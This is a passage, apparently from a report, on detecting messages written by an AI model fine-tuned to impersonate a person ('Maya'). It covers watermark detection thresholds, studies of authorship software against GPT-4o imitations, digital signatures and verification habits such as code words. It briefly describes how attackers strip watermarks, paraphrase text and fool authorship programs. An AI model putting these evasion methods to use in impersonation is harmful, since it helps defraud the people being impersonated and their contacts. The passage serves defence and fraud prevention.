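With a threshold of 4, the detector flags the longer text and misses the shorter one. At this strength, a message needs 48 words to reach the threshold, and many chat messages are shorter. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 would catch the 24-word message, but it would also wrongly flag about 7 in every 1,000 unmarked messages of that length, because they contain at least 12 marked words by chance.

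An operator can overcome this by checking several messages at once. Ten different 24-word messages from the same account, with the same share of marked words, would together score 8.9. This helps when investigating an account that sends many messages, but not with the single text asking Jo for money.

Watermarking a personalised model also makes its writing less like Maya's, because the software steers the model towards marked words even when she would have used others. A short, predictable message such as "happy birthday!" leaves almost no room for a mark. The recipient also can't check for one without the operator's key or a checking service.

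Watermarks help a service recognise its own output, but the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. A private attacker can leave the watermark out or use a second model to paraphrase watermarked text. Similarly, a habit that a person plants in their messages can help them recognise a copy made from those messages.

### Why detectors struggle with a fine-tuned copy

Detectors that need no watermark look for statistical patterns that distinguish AI text from human writing. Fine-tuning on Maya's messages replaces some of those patterns with hers. As Iofinova and colleagues point out, the fine-tuned model's text differs from the original model's and may also differ from that of copies trained on other people's messages. Another proposed defence is for a company to record everything its model writes and compare suspicious text with that record. This doesn't work for a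 copy running on someone's laptop, because its output never reaches the record.

An investigator can ask instead whether Maya wrote the message. Zeng and Nini tested whether imitations by GPT-4o could fool six programs that make this judgement. They gave the model samples of one person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that style. The people came from collections of emails (76 authors), text messages and chats (46) and tweets (60). Each program's result was a log-likelihood ratio:

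log [ probability of the evidence if the same person wrote both / probability if different people did ]

The vast majority of results were negative, which is evidence against the claim that the target person wrote the text. The programs were least confident about emails and most confident about tweets. Elaborate prompts, including one that had the model draft several versions and vote on them, worked no better than a single sentence of instructions.

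Some programs rejected the imitations more reliably than genuine writing by other people. On emails, one program's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for real texts by the wrong author. A likely reason, according to Zeng and Nini, is that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the target and didn't repeat favourite phrases as people do. The programs may therefore have been detecting machine writing as well as the wrong author. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, similarly concludes that AI-assisted texts seem to have distinctive features.

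This helps investigators who face a prompted imitation, but Zeng and Nini did not test fine-tuning. A model trained on thousands of Maya's replies learns to repeat her phrases, which could remove much of the signal. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks using open models fooled authorship programs in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

These programs also need a lot of text. For the tweets, Zeng and Nini had 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 tokens of disputed writing for each author. 500 tokens is about 25 ordinary chat replies, and Jo might already have sent the money by the time she had collected that many.

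### What a recipient can check

Digital signatures let a recipient check where a message came from without judging its style. Maya's phone holds a private key and gives her contacts a matching public one. When she sends a message, her phone computes a signature from the text and the private key, and Jo's phone checks the signature with the public key. If an attacker writes from another device, or changes a word of Maya's message in transit, the check fails.

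A valid signature shows which key signed the message, but not who was holding the phone or whether a model wrote the words. It also helps only if Jo already has the right key for Maya. The Rubio impostor used Signal, which encrypts an impostor's messages to a foreign minister as securely as anyone else's. Jo's app should therefore warn her clearly when a familiar name appears with an unfamiliar key.

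For people without such tools, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) recommends finding the sender's phone number independently and calling it. It advises people to confirm a contact's new number or app through a channel they already trust, and families to agree on a secret word. The agency also suggests listening closely to tone and word choice, but these don't help detect a good imitation.

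A model may have access to Maya's messages, so she and Jo should choose their code word in person, never write it down, and replace it once they have used it. A question about something neither of them has written down is a reasonable substitute.

All of this is harder when the attacker has Maya's unlocked phone, as Birks had his wife's.

| Check | Attacker writes from a new number | Attacker has Maya's unlocked phone |
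|---|---|---|
| Signed message | Fails, if Jo already has Maya's key | Passes, because the phone signs it |
| Call to Maya's usual number | Reaches Maya | Reaches the attacker, who can decline it and text that she is busy |
| Secret word | Stops an attacker who doesn't know it | Stops the attacker, unless the word is on the phone or the attacker is someone she told |
| Call to someone who is with Maya, or a visit | Reaches Maya | Reaches Maya, unless that person is the attacker |

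Calling someone back is also a less reliable way to confirm their identity than it used to be, because an attacker who has their phone could answer with a cloned voice, although keeping up a live conversation that way is harder than leaving a voicemail.

Companies can add a check that doesn't depend on anyone recognising a fake. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa's commentary on the $129 million indictment, describes the false lawyer's handwritten script. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement, the lawyer would say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. This made checking with a colleague feel like disobedience. At one New York investment bank, an employee authorised a payment in an attempted theft of about $2.85 million, and the back office stopped it. Jo can protect herself in a similar way by agreeing with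 Tom that neither will send money to a friend until they have talked to each other.
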